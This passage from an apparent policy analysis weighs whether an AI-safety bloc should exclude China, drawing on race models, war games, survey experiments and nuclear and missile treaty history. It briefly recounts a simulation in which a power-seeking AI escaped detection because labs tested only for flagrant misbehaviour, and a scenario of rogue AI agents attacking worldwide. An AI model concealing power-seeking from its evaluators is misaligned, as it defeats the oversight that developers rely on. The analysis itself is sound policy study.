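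Much of the dispute over a bloc is about the ratio of lead to enmity. Supporters expect a bloc to increase the lead, and critics expect it to increase enmity. If both rise by half, from 0.3 to 0.45 and from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level stays at 0.6. The ratio also limits how much safety a regime can require of its members. If the rules required a safety level of 0.8 at the original lead and enmity, China could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning that way would be worth just under 0.5 to China, so China would prefer it to a bloc victory, which would be worth 0.4.

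The number of teams, *n*, matters too. When everyone knows everyone's capability and µ is smaller than *e*, the average chance of disaster is

1 − µ / (*e*(*n* + 1)).

If µ = 0.3 and *e* = 0.4, five teams have an 87.5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and two teams have a 75 percent chance. These percentages are high because a small µ means that skill counts for little compared with cutting corners. They are not forecasts. If a bloc merged four of the five teams into one, it would lower the risk to 75 percent. But if the split with the remaining team doubled enmity to 0.8, the risk would return to 87.5 percent.

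Enmity cannot go above 1 in this model, so if it started at 0.6, even the most hostile split could not cancel the benefit of going from five teams to two. When relations are already terrible, forming a bloc can do little to worsen them. This is a formal version of the reply that Beijing is already racing as hard as it can.

The model is not a perfect fit for a bloc. Armstrong and colleagues assume the same enmity between every pair of teams, whereas a bloc would probably reduce enmity among its members and increase it toward China. Amodei's plan would also keep the American companies separate under common rules, so it would bring the benefit of fewer teams only to the extent that those rules stopped the companies from cutting safety to get ahead.

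Fewer teams are usually safer, but adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only the weak teams take big risks, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. In most other cases, Armstrong and colleagues favour merging teams and reducing enmity, for instance through shared technology or joint projects. A bloc without China might merge teams but increase enmity. A regime that included China could achieve both aims, and if it held, its members would have no serious rival left to race.

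### When the laggard gambles

In Armstrong's model, each team chooses once and then the race ends. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states over many rounds. In each round, a state can deploy its current technology or wait to understand it better. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives a state the best chance of winning but also the greatest chance of causing a disaster. A state that waits long enough learns to use the technology safely, but its rival may have won by then.

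In Stafford and colleagues' main result, the state that is behind deploys early only if it strongly wants to avoid losing and its cruder technology has a decent chance of working. In that case, the race becomes safer if that state catches up, because it can then get the same performance with less risk. If it does not much mind losing, or has little chance of winning, it waits, and a gap between the two states is safer than a tie. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the end of a running race, when runners far behind give up but those only somewhat behind know that cutting a corner is their only chance to win.

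A bigger lead is therefore not always safer. China has strong models only months behind, so it seems more likely to take dangerous risks to catch up than to give up. A bloc that widened the gap a little and increased enmity a lot might leave China both desperate and capable, which is the worst combination. If the bloc cut off enough chips, it might push China so far back that taking those risks made no sense. The model measures knowledge in steps rather than months, so a government can't use it to work out how large a lead would have that effect.

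Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results to justify widening or narrowing gaps between great powers. They think reducing enmity may be better, because greater enmity never lowers the risk in their model and often raises it. Their paper is a preliminary draft. When the model has several equilibria, they report the risk in the safest one, so real governments could end up in a riskier one.

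The draft also implies that sharing safety research with China could increase the overall danger, because states that had been afraid to deploy a powerful technology may do so once it is somewhat safer. This is less of a problem when enmity is high, since those states would have deployed it anyway. A hostile split would therefore strengthen the case for giving China safety techniques, although it would probably make members less willing to share them.

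*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that can either race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. The model includes the possibility that losing control of superintelligence could harm a state far more than winning the race would benefit it.

Four situations can result. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If they are close together and fear it too little, both race. In between, there may be a situation in which each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. The fourth, which the paper calls "Subversion", most resembles a bloc without China. The leader fears catastrophe enough to pause and has a good chance of winning anyway, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races.

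In that situation the laggard races because it thinks the prize outweighs the danger. It would be more likely to pause if it feared losing control of AI as much as the leader does, or if the leader's victory threatened it less. Roussel and colleagues find that a joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage. A bloc might therefore help by promising to share the benefits of AI, if China believed the promise. Talk of democracies gaining an overwhelming military advantage would give the laggard more reason to race.

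### What each side knows

Excluding China would also affect what Washington and Beijing know about each other. A regime that included both countries might have inspectors report on their laboratories, but if a bloc formed without China, each side would have to guess what the other was doing.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends Armstrong's model by letting luck affect who wins. In the model, public information about states' capabilities is, on balance, safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. A race is decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory very likely. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close together and cut corners on safety. In one simulation with strong enmity, secrecy becomes safer at about the point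 where an advantage of 0.1 in performance would raise the chance of winning from 50 to 65 percent.

The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can do harm. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by the time it learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly disclosing its true capabilities. AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stocks, so similar mistakes are at least as likely.

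If AI begins to improve itself quickly, however, the race could become very decisive, meaning that a small lead would be enough to win. Proof that the rivals were level might then make them race harder. This is a reason for caution about publishing test results, but it is a weaker argument against inspections as part of an agreement, because Emery-Xu and colleagues do not let the states in their model make agreements. They note that information could play a different role if states could respond to each other's behaviour.

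Two of their other results support including China. The race becomes more dangerous when the eventual loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, because each side then gets less of the benefit of its own care. This seems the more realistic case, since an AI accident could come from either country. They also find that a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocratic rival that cuts corners than against another democracy. If that applied here, members might weaken their own limits in response to Chinese carelessness, even if China had not sped up.

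Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that can respond to each other and change how fast they develop AI at any time. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the better of the two firms' AIs gets ahead of safety research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

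If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, they can keep to the pace of safety research in equilibrium, and racing regardless of the danger is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be an equilibrium. In one example from this middle range, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing afterwards. The leader loses its lead, and the period of safety is only temporary. It earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

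The difference is only about 1.5 percent, and it changes sign if the danger is great enough. A leader then gains from slowing down briefly even when its rival never does. It can therefore make sense for a bloc to slow down without expecting China to reciprocate, provided its members believe that they are in real danger themselves. The case for doing so is stronger the more dangerous they think the next models are.

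Hidden progress makes mutual restraint harder. If doing safety research halves a firm's speed, a firm that can hide its work for six months can gain three months on its rival before the rival notices. The longer the delay in detection, the more a firm gains by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten that delay. If American companies had such evaluators and Chinese companies did not, Beijing could learn something about the bloc's restraint, but the bloc would still have to infer China's progress from intelligence and released models.

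### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Much of the argument about inviting China depends on which of two simple games the governments are playing. The table ranks the possible outcomes for one government, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome for one government | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races while the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
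| It holds back while the other races | 1 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that supporters of racing have this situation in mind, and objects that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If China's choice depends on America's, Washington cannot work out its best response by treating China's decision as fixed.

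Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that global competition in AI is more like a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who expects the others to help will join them, and otherwise will go after a rabbit. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both stable outcomes, although everyone prefers the stag.

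If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, inviting China into the regime would achieve little by itself. Both governments could sign an agreement and keep racing, unless inspections and penalties made cheating unattractive. But the same reasoning counts against a bloc that slows down without China, because slowing down while China races is its members' worst outcome. A supporter of such a bloc must think that its lead protects it, or that the danger is great enough to make slowing down worthwhile anyway.

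In a stag hunt, inviting China could change the outcome by changing what each side expects the other to do. If one treats the ranks in the table as amounts, a government should hold back when it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If being left behind were worth −2 instead of 1, that threshold would rise to 80 percent. Inspections would make restraint more believable, and would make being left behind less harmful by giving a government time to react if the other side cheated. Excluding China in a hostile way could make it expect a race and so cause one that neither side wanted.

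Babic and Wong give good reasons to cooperate, but they don't quite show that governments face a stag hunt over frontier AI. They point out that many people can use an AI model without depriving one another of it, and that both countries gain from trade and from avoiding dangerous mistakes. But two rivals cannot both have military superiority. A government that valued superiority most might trade with its rival and still race to build the strongest AI.

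The two governments might also rank the outcomes differently. If Washington preferred mutual restraint but Beijing preferred to be the only one racing, an invitation would have to offer China something beyond reassurance. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, studies a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a similar bargain, under which states give up nuclear weapons and receive help with civilian nuclear power.

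Sharing knowledge can stop a race where payments fail. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it has no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that receives all the money at once can take it and resume racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, so the leader has a reason to keep its promise. Neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly.

Stafford and Trager also cast doubt on the idea that a large lead gives the bloc leverage in negotiations. When ordinary advances in AI are valuable and the stakes of finishing first are high, the players in their model can avoid a race only if the laggard is close enough to force the leader to make a deal. A laggard far behind will stay out of the race without a deal only if ordinary advances are worth little. AI is already very valuable, so the first case seems closer to the present. If so, the 12-to-24-month lead that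 Anthropic hopes for could make a deal harder to reach, even if China became more eager for one.

### How much time a lead buys

These models do not say how many months a bloc would gain, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea. The figures that follow are illustrative and come from none of the papers. Let *L* be the lead in months, *s* the members' pace during a slowdown and *r* the outsider's pace, where 1 is the members' full pace and *r* is greater than *s*. As in the earlier calculation, the outsider catches up after *L*/(*r* − *s*) months. Over that time, the members give up 1 − *s* months of progress every month. When the outsider draws level, they have therefore delayed their own AI by

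*L*(1 − *s*) / (*r* − *s*) months.

For a bloc with a 12-month lead, the delay in months is as follows:

| Members' pace | Outsider at 0.8 | Outsider at 1 | Outsider at 1.25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.75 | 60 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 0 (full stop) | 15 | 12 | 9.6 |

If China moves at the members' full pace, the delay equals the members' lead, however sharply they slow down. They can choose only how quickly to use up that lead. If China moves faster or slower than that, how sharply the members slow down matters a great deal. A gentle slowdown gains the most delay when chip controls hold China back, and loses the most when China speeds up.

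If exclusion raises the outsider's pace from 1 to 1.25 while the members go at half speed, the delay falls from 12 months to 8, and the bloc would need a lead of 18 months instead of 12 to restore the original delay. More generally, if the members' pace is *s* and exclusion raises the outsider's pace from *r*₁ to *r*₂, the lead must grow by a factor of (*r*₂ − *s*)/(*r*₁ − *s*) to keep the delay the same. For a rise from 1 to 1.25, that factor is 1.5 if the members go at half speed and 2 if they go at three-quarters speed.

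Exclusion and export controls together could both raise and lower the outsider's pace. If resentment added 0.25 and the loss of chips subtracted 0.2, the pace would rise from 1 to 1.05, and a bloc at half speed would delay its AI by about 11 months. The bloc would then need a lead of only 13.2 months to break even. Critics can therefore be right that exclusion would make China try harder, even if it has little effect on the bloc's time.

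The calculation leaves out how careful the outsider is. If China sped up by skipping safety tests, the added risk could outweigh the benefit of the months of delay. The calculation also assumes that both sides progress at a constant pace, which they would not if AI increasingly did the research, and that members keep to their limits without free-riding on one another. The value of each month is uncertain too, because researchers may learn more from a month studying a more capable model than from a month studying today's.

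Finally, the formula assumes that the bloc uses up its whole lead. In Armstrong's model, when the teams know they are exactly level, the winner takes no precautions, because its safety level is Δ/*e* and Δ is zero. In Stafford and colleagues' model, rivals can be more careful when level, because each still hopes to master the technology safely before the other wins. If Armstrong's version is closer to the truth, a bloc would have to stop slowing down before China caught up, or use the time to reach an agreement with it.

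## What simulated races and survey experiments show

In the formal models, a country that falls behind can cut corners on safety or give up. People who play such a country in simulated races sometimes attack the leader instead. A lead that gave the bloc time for safety work would be worth much less if it also provoked a war.

### Intelligence Rising

Most of what researchers know about this comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the AI race. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. Players usually form four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Some act for governments such as the United States and China, and others for AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft or Baidu.

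In each round of the game, the teams decide how to spend their resources and can make some moves in secret. Dice determine whether a risky move succeeds, and a moderator works out the consequences. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

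The players' choice of the embargo is some evidence of how people behave when they fear losing a race. But the moderator decided how the embargo affected the risk of war, and that ruling only shows what the people who run the game believe about Beijing, so it can't count as independent support for the critics.

The attacks on leaders are better evidence, because players chose them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams in second place felt justified in attacking the leader when no earlier treaty had reassured them. Axios describes governments using military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", and adds that the game's developers have become more concerned about this. Some games with strong safety efforts still ended badly because a state that was behind started a conflict.

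This is a more serious problem for a bloc than losing part of its lead if China speeds up, because a missile strike on the members' data centres could end the plan. But the runners-up lacked reassurance, which a bloc might be able to give China without admitting it, for instance by promising not to use advanced AI to disarm China and letting Chinese inspectors check. Without the inspectors, China would have little reason to believe the promise.

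The games also don't prove that treaties prevent attacks. Nobody assigned treaties to some groups and not others, and players who manage to sign a treaty probably get on better to begin with. The number of games is also small. Suppose, with invented figures, that runners-up attacked in 8 of 20 games without a treaty (40 percent) and in 5 of 23 games with one (22 percent). A gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

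Players acting as China also treated alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) as important. If real Chinese leaders did the same, a joint regime would be easier to negotiate, and there would be less reason to fear that an excluded China would abandon its safety work.

Most of the players were not Chinese, however. A British academic playing Beijing has only read about the Communist Party, has no career in it to protect, and did not experience the American chip controls as something done to his own country. People who give up a day for a game about AI are also likely to care more about alignment than the average official in any country. On military questions, the bias could be the opposite, with Western players making China too aggressive because they expect it to be. The finding about runners-up would be more convincing if American teams that fell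 behind attacked just as readily, because then the cause would be their position in the race and not the players' ideas about China.

Company teams generally raced one another, and they stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. A bloc would have to deal with that behaviour whether or not China belonged to it.

### Games in which China was part of the agreement

Some players have tried to include China in an agreement. In one such game, according to a participant's later account, the American team spent six years of game time seeking an international agreement on AI. All the major actors eventually agreed to stop most work on capabilities and concentrate on safety. China signed even though it had been secretly building an advantage in cyberwarfare since the first round. The agreement at first had no arbiter, gave governments no assurance of oversight, and left out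 some AI companies.

Six years is much longer than a lead of several months. If real negotiations took anything like that long, the United States would have to act in the meantime, and limits among allies would be one option. But what the allies did while they waited would affect the negotiations.

Two exercises from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, allow a more direct comparison, although only one participant's account of them is public. The first resembled "Plan A", a scenario in which an unusually competent American government is very worried about AI and leads an international agreement to pause it for as long as possible. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose Washington. The pause went ahead, and the humans won easily.

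The second exercise reversed the roles. China was the competent and worried government, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other players acted as they expected their real counterparts to act. This time the AIs won easily. China could not get a pause because the United States had far more computing power and more influence abroad. Missile strikes destroyed data centres, which made Taiwan's chip factories even more important. American laboratories did not notice that their AI was seeking power, because they tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which it would have avoided anyway.

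The participant attributed the difference to what each side could expect without a deal. The United States would probably win the race, at some risk of losing control of AI, so China was happy to accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the future. When China made the offer, the United States was ahead and stubborn, and China had nothing the Americans wanted.

In these games, the United States was powerful enough to get an agreement easily when it wanted one and to prevent one when it didn't. China's willingness to join mattered much less. This gives some support to Anthropic's view that a large lead provides leverage, but it also fits the model in which a leader who is far enough ahead has no reason to make a deal.

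Two games cannot establish that. The player representing the AI draws its goals partly at random, and in some games those goals are harmless, so luck affects who wins. The second game began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time, and one of the organisers thought China could have played more boldly. The games compare two ways of seeking a joint pause, but neither included a bloc that slowed down without China, which is the policy in dispute.

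The first game also began with an American government willing to make an offer that China would accept. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that a real American government would make one. Plan A gives China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman thinks these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. But a deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment enforced by technology. If he is right, very few deals may be acceptable to both governments, and a game in which the American team starts out wanting such a deal will overstate the chance of finding one.

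### When only Washington is in the room

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play members of the Principals Committee, the group of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. RAND gives them a crisis that also marks a step toward much more powerful AI. With a facilitator playing the national security adviser, they discuss options their staffs have prepared and then recommend a response to the president.

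*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants had to respond to the development of an "AGI". Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they took AGI to mean. Those who believed that the first country to get it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

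A bloc's public arguments for keeping its lead could have the same effect on its members' own officials. The more they believe that a lead is decisive, the less patience they will have for pacing and for the consultations with allies that a bloc requires. Chinese officials who share this belief may react the same way, but an exercise cannot show that if every participant plays an American.

Another scenario, "Robot Insurgency", begins with a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* found that participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself, and that these responses were incompatible. A government that wrongly blamed China might retaliate against the country whose help it most needed to shut the agents down. This is a practical reason to keep a channel open to Beijing for reporting AI accidents. China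 would not have to join a regime to use such a channel, though shared inspections under a regime would give each side better reasons to believe the other's reports.

### How hostile language affects the public

Governments also have to win public support for their agreements at home. In his letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci cited a study on negative portrayals of adversaries without naming it. His description fits *The cost of dehumanization* (Ghosn and Bayram, 2025), a survey experiment that tested whether Americans would accept cooperation with Iran against a shared threat, the terrorist group ISIS, after a politician had vilified Iran.

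The polling company YouGov recruited 1,000 Americans in October and November 2018. They all read about ISIS attacks and then a fictional news report in which the CIA director and the country's top military officer said the United States needed Iran's cooperation to defeat ISIS in Syria. They also read about a fictional senator, John Ramsey, who had changed his mind and now agreed with the two officials. Ghosn and Bayram randomly varied the senator's party and his earlier statements. In one version he had simply opposed any cooperation with Iran. In the other he had said that a "messianic apocalyptic cult" ran the country, and had compared an agreement with Iran to one with the devil.

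Respondents then rated their support for cooperation from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). When the senator was a Republican, the harsher language lowered the average from 2.85 to 2.45. This drop of 0.4 points is about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, and with about 227 people in each group, it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The estimated share who strongly supported cooperation fell from 20 to 9 percent, and the share who strongly opposed it rose from 7 to 16 percent. When the senator was a Democrat, each of these shares moved by only about 4 percentage points.

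Ghosn and Bayram suggest that vilification makes people ignore favourable information about an enemy and distrust its motives. It may also make cooperation feel immoral, because people like to think of themselves as the enemy's opposite. Even so, 64 percent of all respondents in the experiment supported working with Iran. Those exposed to the worst language were almost evenly divided.

The experiment's wording makes its result hard to apply to AI. Amodei called China authoritarian and a "grave danger", which is much milder than comparing its government to the devil. The milder version in the experiment was also hostile, because the senator rejected cooperation under any circumstances. The experiment therefore measures the added harm of vilification, and does not show that describing China as a serious military threat would have the same effect. Americans also may not take cues from Amodei,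 a company executive, as they do from a senator.

If the effect did carry over, it would mainly hurt the last step of Amodei's plan, in which democracies try to reach an agreement with China. Forming a bloc of allies does not require the public to trust Beijing, and fear of China might even help win support for it. But the language that helped form the bloc could then make it harder to widen. Falcucci would rather emphasise both sides' shared vulnerability, as in the Cold War talks on limiting strategic arms.

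People also judge an agreement by who proposes it. Ghosn and Bayram cite an experiment from 1990 in which Americans liked a disarmament plan better when they thought it came from President Reagan than when they thought it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In another, from 2002, Israelis and Palestinians both rated peace plans lower when they believed the other side had written them. A US-led bloc that offers China a finished set of rules may get the same reaction, however fair the rules are, and so may China when it invites Washington into WAICO. Drafting the rules together would help more than inviting the other side afterwards, even on generous terms.

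Ghosn and Bayram surveyed only Americans. They see no reason why other publics should react differently, but they did not test this or ask about restrictions on technology. A more relevant experiment would tell some Chinese respondents that a bloc had formed without inviting China, and others that Beijing had turned down an invitation. It would then compare how many in each group wanted faster AI development or looser safety checks. In the United States, a useful experiment would compare support for a limit on American AI companies with support for the same limit when respondents are told that Chinese companies are exempt. A government can't learn how voters would react to that exemption from polls that cover only whether AI should slow down.

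### From players and voters to leaders

Leaders can ignore their own rhetoric when they have reason to. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later signed a missile agreement with it. Ghosn and Bayram suspect that hostile images affect leaders less than they affect the public, because leaders see classified information. But they also cite the first President Bush, who changed his mind about Gorbachev only after a long run of evidence and, finally, the fall of the Berlin Wall. If an American president took that long to trust a Chinese offer on AI, the whole of the present lead could be gone by then.

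Public opinion probably constrains American leaders more than Chinese leaders. An American president has to think about Congress and the next election. Chinese leaders do not face competitive national elections, although they may worry about looking weak if nationalists at home see a foreign bloc as an insult. A survey in China would therefore show how much public support there would be for speeding up AI development, but not whether the country's leaders would choose to do so.

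Role-play comes closer to the real decision, because players have to choose under pressure against opponents who respond. But players don't suffer the consequences of a war they start, which probably makes attacks more common in games than they would be in reality. The games are more useful for finding dangerous options than for estimating how often governments would choose them. Countries other than China have such options too. For example, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, has recommended an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China's AI development.

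## Earlier regimes that began without China

Several times since 1963, other states have set up an important international arrangement without China, and these real cases can be compared with the games. The arrangements covered nuclear tests, missile exports, a space station and the ozone layer. If being left out makes China speed up, its work in each field should have gone faster afterwards than its earlier plans implied. Those plans have to be the baseline, because a programme that was already set to grow would have grown anyway.

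### The test ban of 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 25 July 1963, banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The three countries had together already tested hundreds of weapons, while China had not yet tested any. China later exploded its first device on a tower in the desert.

Six days later Beijing called for a conference of heads of government on destroying all nuclear weapons, according to *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. When China tested its first bomb, on 16 October 1964, *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) called the treaty "a big fraud" meant to consolidate the three powers' nuclear monopoly, and said that China was developing nuclear weapons "under compulsion".

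Beijing thus saw the treaty as containment, with some reason. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) presents declassified American documents from the period. In January 1963 Averell Harriman, who took part in the Moscow negotiations that July, suggested that working with the Soviet Union might "compel China to stop nuclear development". In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the defence secretary a study of ways to make China accept a test ban, from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons facilities.

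Any state could sign the treaty, so China's absence was still a refusal. In June 1966 Beijing said it would not take part "under any circumstance", according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Limited Test Ban*. But the option to sign meant little, because China had no say in the terms, which would have stopped it just short of a bomb, and it had already declared that agreements made without it did not bind it.

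The treaty may have made China work faster, but the main push for its first bomb came earlier. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, dates the official start of the weapons programme to 15 January 1955. In November 1962, eight months before the treaty, China's leaders set up a commission under Premier Zhou Enlai to bring the first test forward. Designers submitted a preliminary theoretical design in March 1963.

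An American forecast also supports this, but the Chinese chronology is better evidence because the American analysts got the date right partly by luck. On 24 July 1963, the day before the negotiators finished, US intelligence estimated that China could test a device in early 1964 at the earliest, and in late 1964 or 1965 if it met a normal number of difficulties. The actual date fits this estimate well. But in the estimate, which the Office of the Historian published as *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, the analysts assumed that the bomb would use plutonium, and the Chinese bomb used uranium. They had thought that China could not make weapon-grade uranium before 1966, and probably not before 1968.

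The treaty may have influenced the exact date. In *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Explosion*, Zhou (1964) gave Mao three options: test that autumn, test the following April or May and also drop a bomb from an aircraft, or wait until China had a second set of bases and was producing missiles. Mao chose the autumn. "Since it will scare people, let's do it earlier," he said, according to ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an extract from a history by M. Taylor Fravel. The quarrel over the treaty could have made Mao keener to scare people, but the device was almost ready and he was only deciding when to explode it.

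The case for a real acceleration is stronger for the hydrogen bomb. In November 1964 the responsible minister, Liu Jie, told Zhou that it would take three to five years. Zhou replied that five years was too long, and Mao thought even three was too slow. The ministry set a target of 1968, which Liu defended by saying that no other country would have gone from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb so quickly. China tested its first hydrogen device in December 1966. Theoretical work had begun in 1960, before the treaty, and this burst of effort came more than a year after the treaty and immediately after the first atomic bomb had worked. The treaty may have added to Beijing's sense of threat, but the timing suggests that the atomic bomb's success and China's ambition mattered more.

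China had suffered a much more damaging exclusion four years before the treaty. In June 1959 the Soviet Union told Beijing that it would not deliver the model bomb and technical data it had promised, and by August 1960 its last nuclear advisers had gone home. China code-named its first bomb 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter. Shen and Xia, in *Between Aid and Restriction*, call the end of Soviet aid a significant setback that came far too late to stop the programme. American analysts also thought the cut-off had slowed China materially. It probably strengthened China's resolve, but for a few years the lost help seems to have mattered more. This denial of technology resembles today's chip controls more closely than the test ban does.

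The treaty had clearer effects on diplomacy. Wang (2020) finds that it aggravated the existing split between Beijing and Moscow. It also gave China a grievance that many newly independent countries shared. In a note accompanying Zhang's article, Nicola Leveringhaus describes how governments in Asia and Africa welcomed the Chinese test as a blow to a white monopoly, although Japan, India and Taiwan criticised it. Washington had planned a publicity campaign to limit the political benefit to China. Staying outside a treaty that most of the world had signed harmed China's diplomatic standing less than one might have expected.

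### China's later nuclear treaties

China did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, 29 years after it refused the test ban. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had tested a weapon before 1967, so China could join without giving up its arsenal. Its view of nuclear monopolies arguably changed once it was part of one. Gill and Medeiros write in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that from 1992 onwards China signed three major arms control treaties it had "lambasted for years".

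According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China took part in negotiating the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty from beginning to end and was the second country to sign it, after the United States, in September 1996. But China had kept testing after the United States and Russia stopped. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* explains that Chinese designers needed time to perfect a warhead small and light enough for a mobile missile. Taking part in the negotiations did not make China stop testing early, and it accepted the ban when the ban no longer blocked the weapon it wanted.

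This complicates both sides of the argument about AI. China can evidently accept limits on a military technology, even ones it once denounced, if they leave it in a position it finds acceptable. But a country that expects such limits has a reason to reach that position before they arrive. If Beijing thought a joint AI regime was three years away, it might speed up its AI development until then. A bloc could have the same effect if it told China that it might join later, on terms that depended on how advanced Chinese AI was by then.

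Treaties may also have mattered less to China's nuclear programme than diplomats tend to assume. China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026) attributes the programme's path to material constraints, imitation of other powers, the influence of China's arms industry, and the intuition of leaders such as Mao and Xi.

### The missile club

The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987 to limit exports of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It is an informal association not based on a treaty. China was not a founder, and it was already selling missiles abroad. Its sale of intermediate-range missiles to Saudi Arabia became public in 1988.

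Over the next 15 years Washington and Beijing repeated much the same cycle several times. In 1992 China promised to abide by the MTCR's rules (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Analysis of Missile Control Agreement between China and the U.S*, 2007). In August 1993 the United States sanctioned China for selling M-11 missile components to Pakistan. In October 1994 Washington agreed to lift the sanctions in exchange for a new pledge. Wolfsthal (1994) wrote in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* that "history repeated itself."

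It did so again in November 2000. China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, using the MTCR's definition of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. In return, the Clinton administration resumed processing applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets and dropped sanctions over past transfers to Pakistan and Iran, according to *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000). Less than a year later, Washington imposed new sanctions because a Chinese company had transferred missile technology to Pakistan. In 2003 Washington sanctioned the Chinese arms manufacturer Norinco, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005).

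Chinese law nevertheless moved closer to the MTCR's rules. In August 2002 the government published the export controls it had promised (Gordon 2002, *China Issues Missile Export Controls*), and in July 2004 it applied to join. The members failed to reach a consensus that October, and in September 2005 they decided not to take up the question, according to the Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a page last updated in 2026, still describes the application as under review. China was excluded in the full sense, because it had asked to join.

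The evidence does not show a surge in Chinese missile exports after the club formed or after it failed to admit China. The transfers that led to sanctions in 1993 and 2001 involved components and technology, whereas China had earlier sold Saudi Arabia whole missiles. But the transfers did not stop, and in 2023 and 2024 the United States again sanctioned Chinese companies for supplying Pakistan's missile programme. Sanctions are a poor measure of exports, since they depend on what American intelligence finds and on what the US government wants from China. China seems to have made its promises mainly to get sanctions lifted and to get satellites to launch. It is hard to say whether China would have kept them better as a member.

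China's record in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports, suggests that membership would not have solved the problem. After joining, China insisted on building two reactors in Pakistan that the group's guidelines would have forbidden, arguing that it had announced the plan three weeks before becoming a member. *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, also from the Arms Control Association, quotes one critic asking what the point was of having China in the group at all. China found ways to keep helping Pakistan both as a member of the suppliers group and while outside the missile regime.

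### Whether exclusion produced Tiangong

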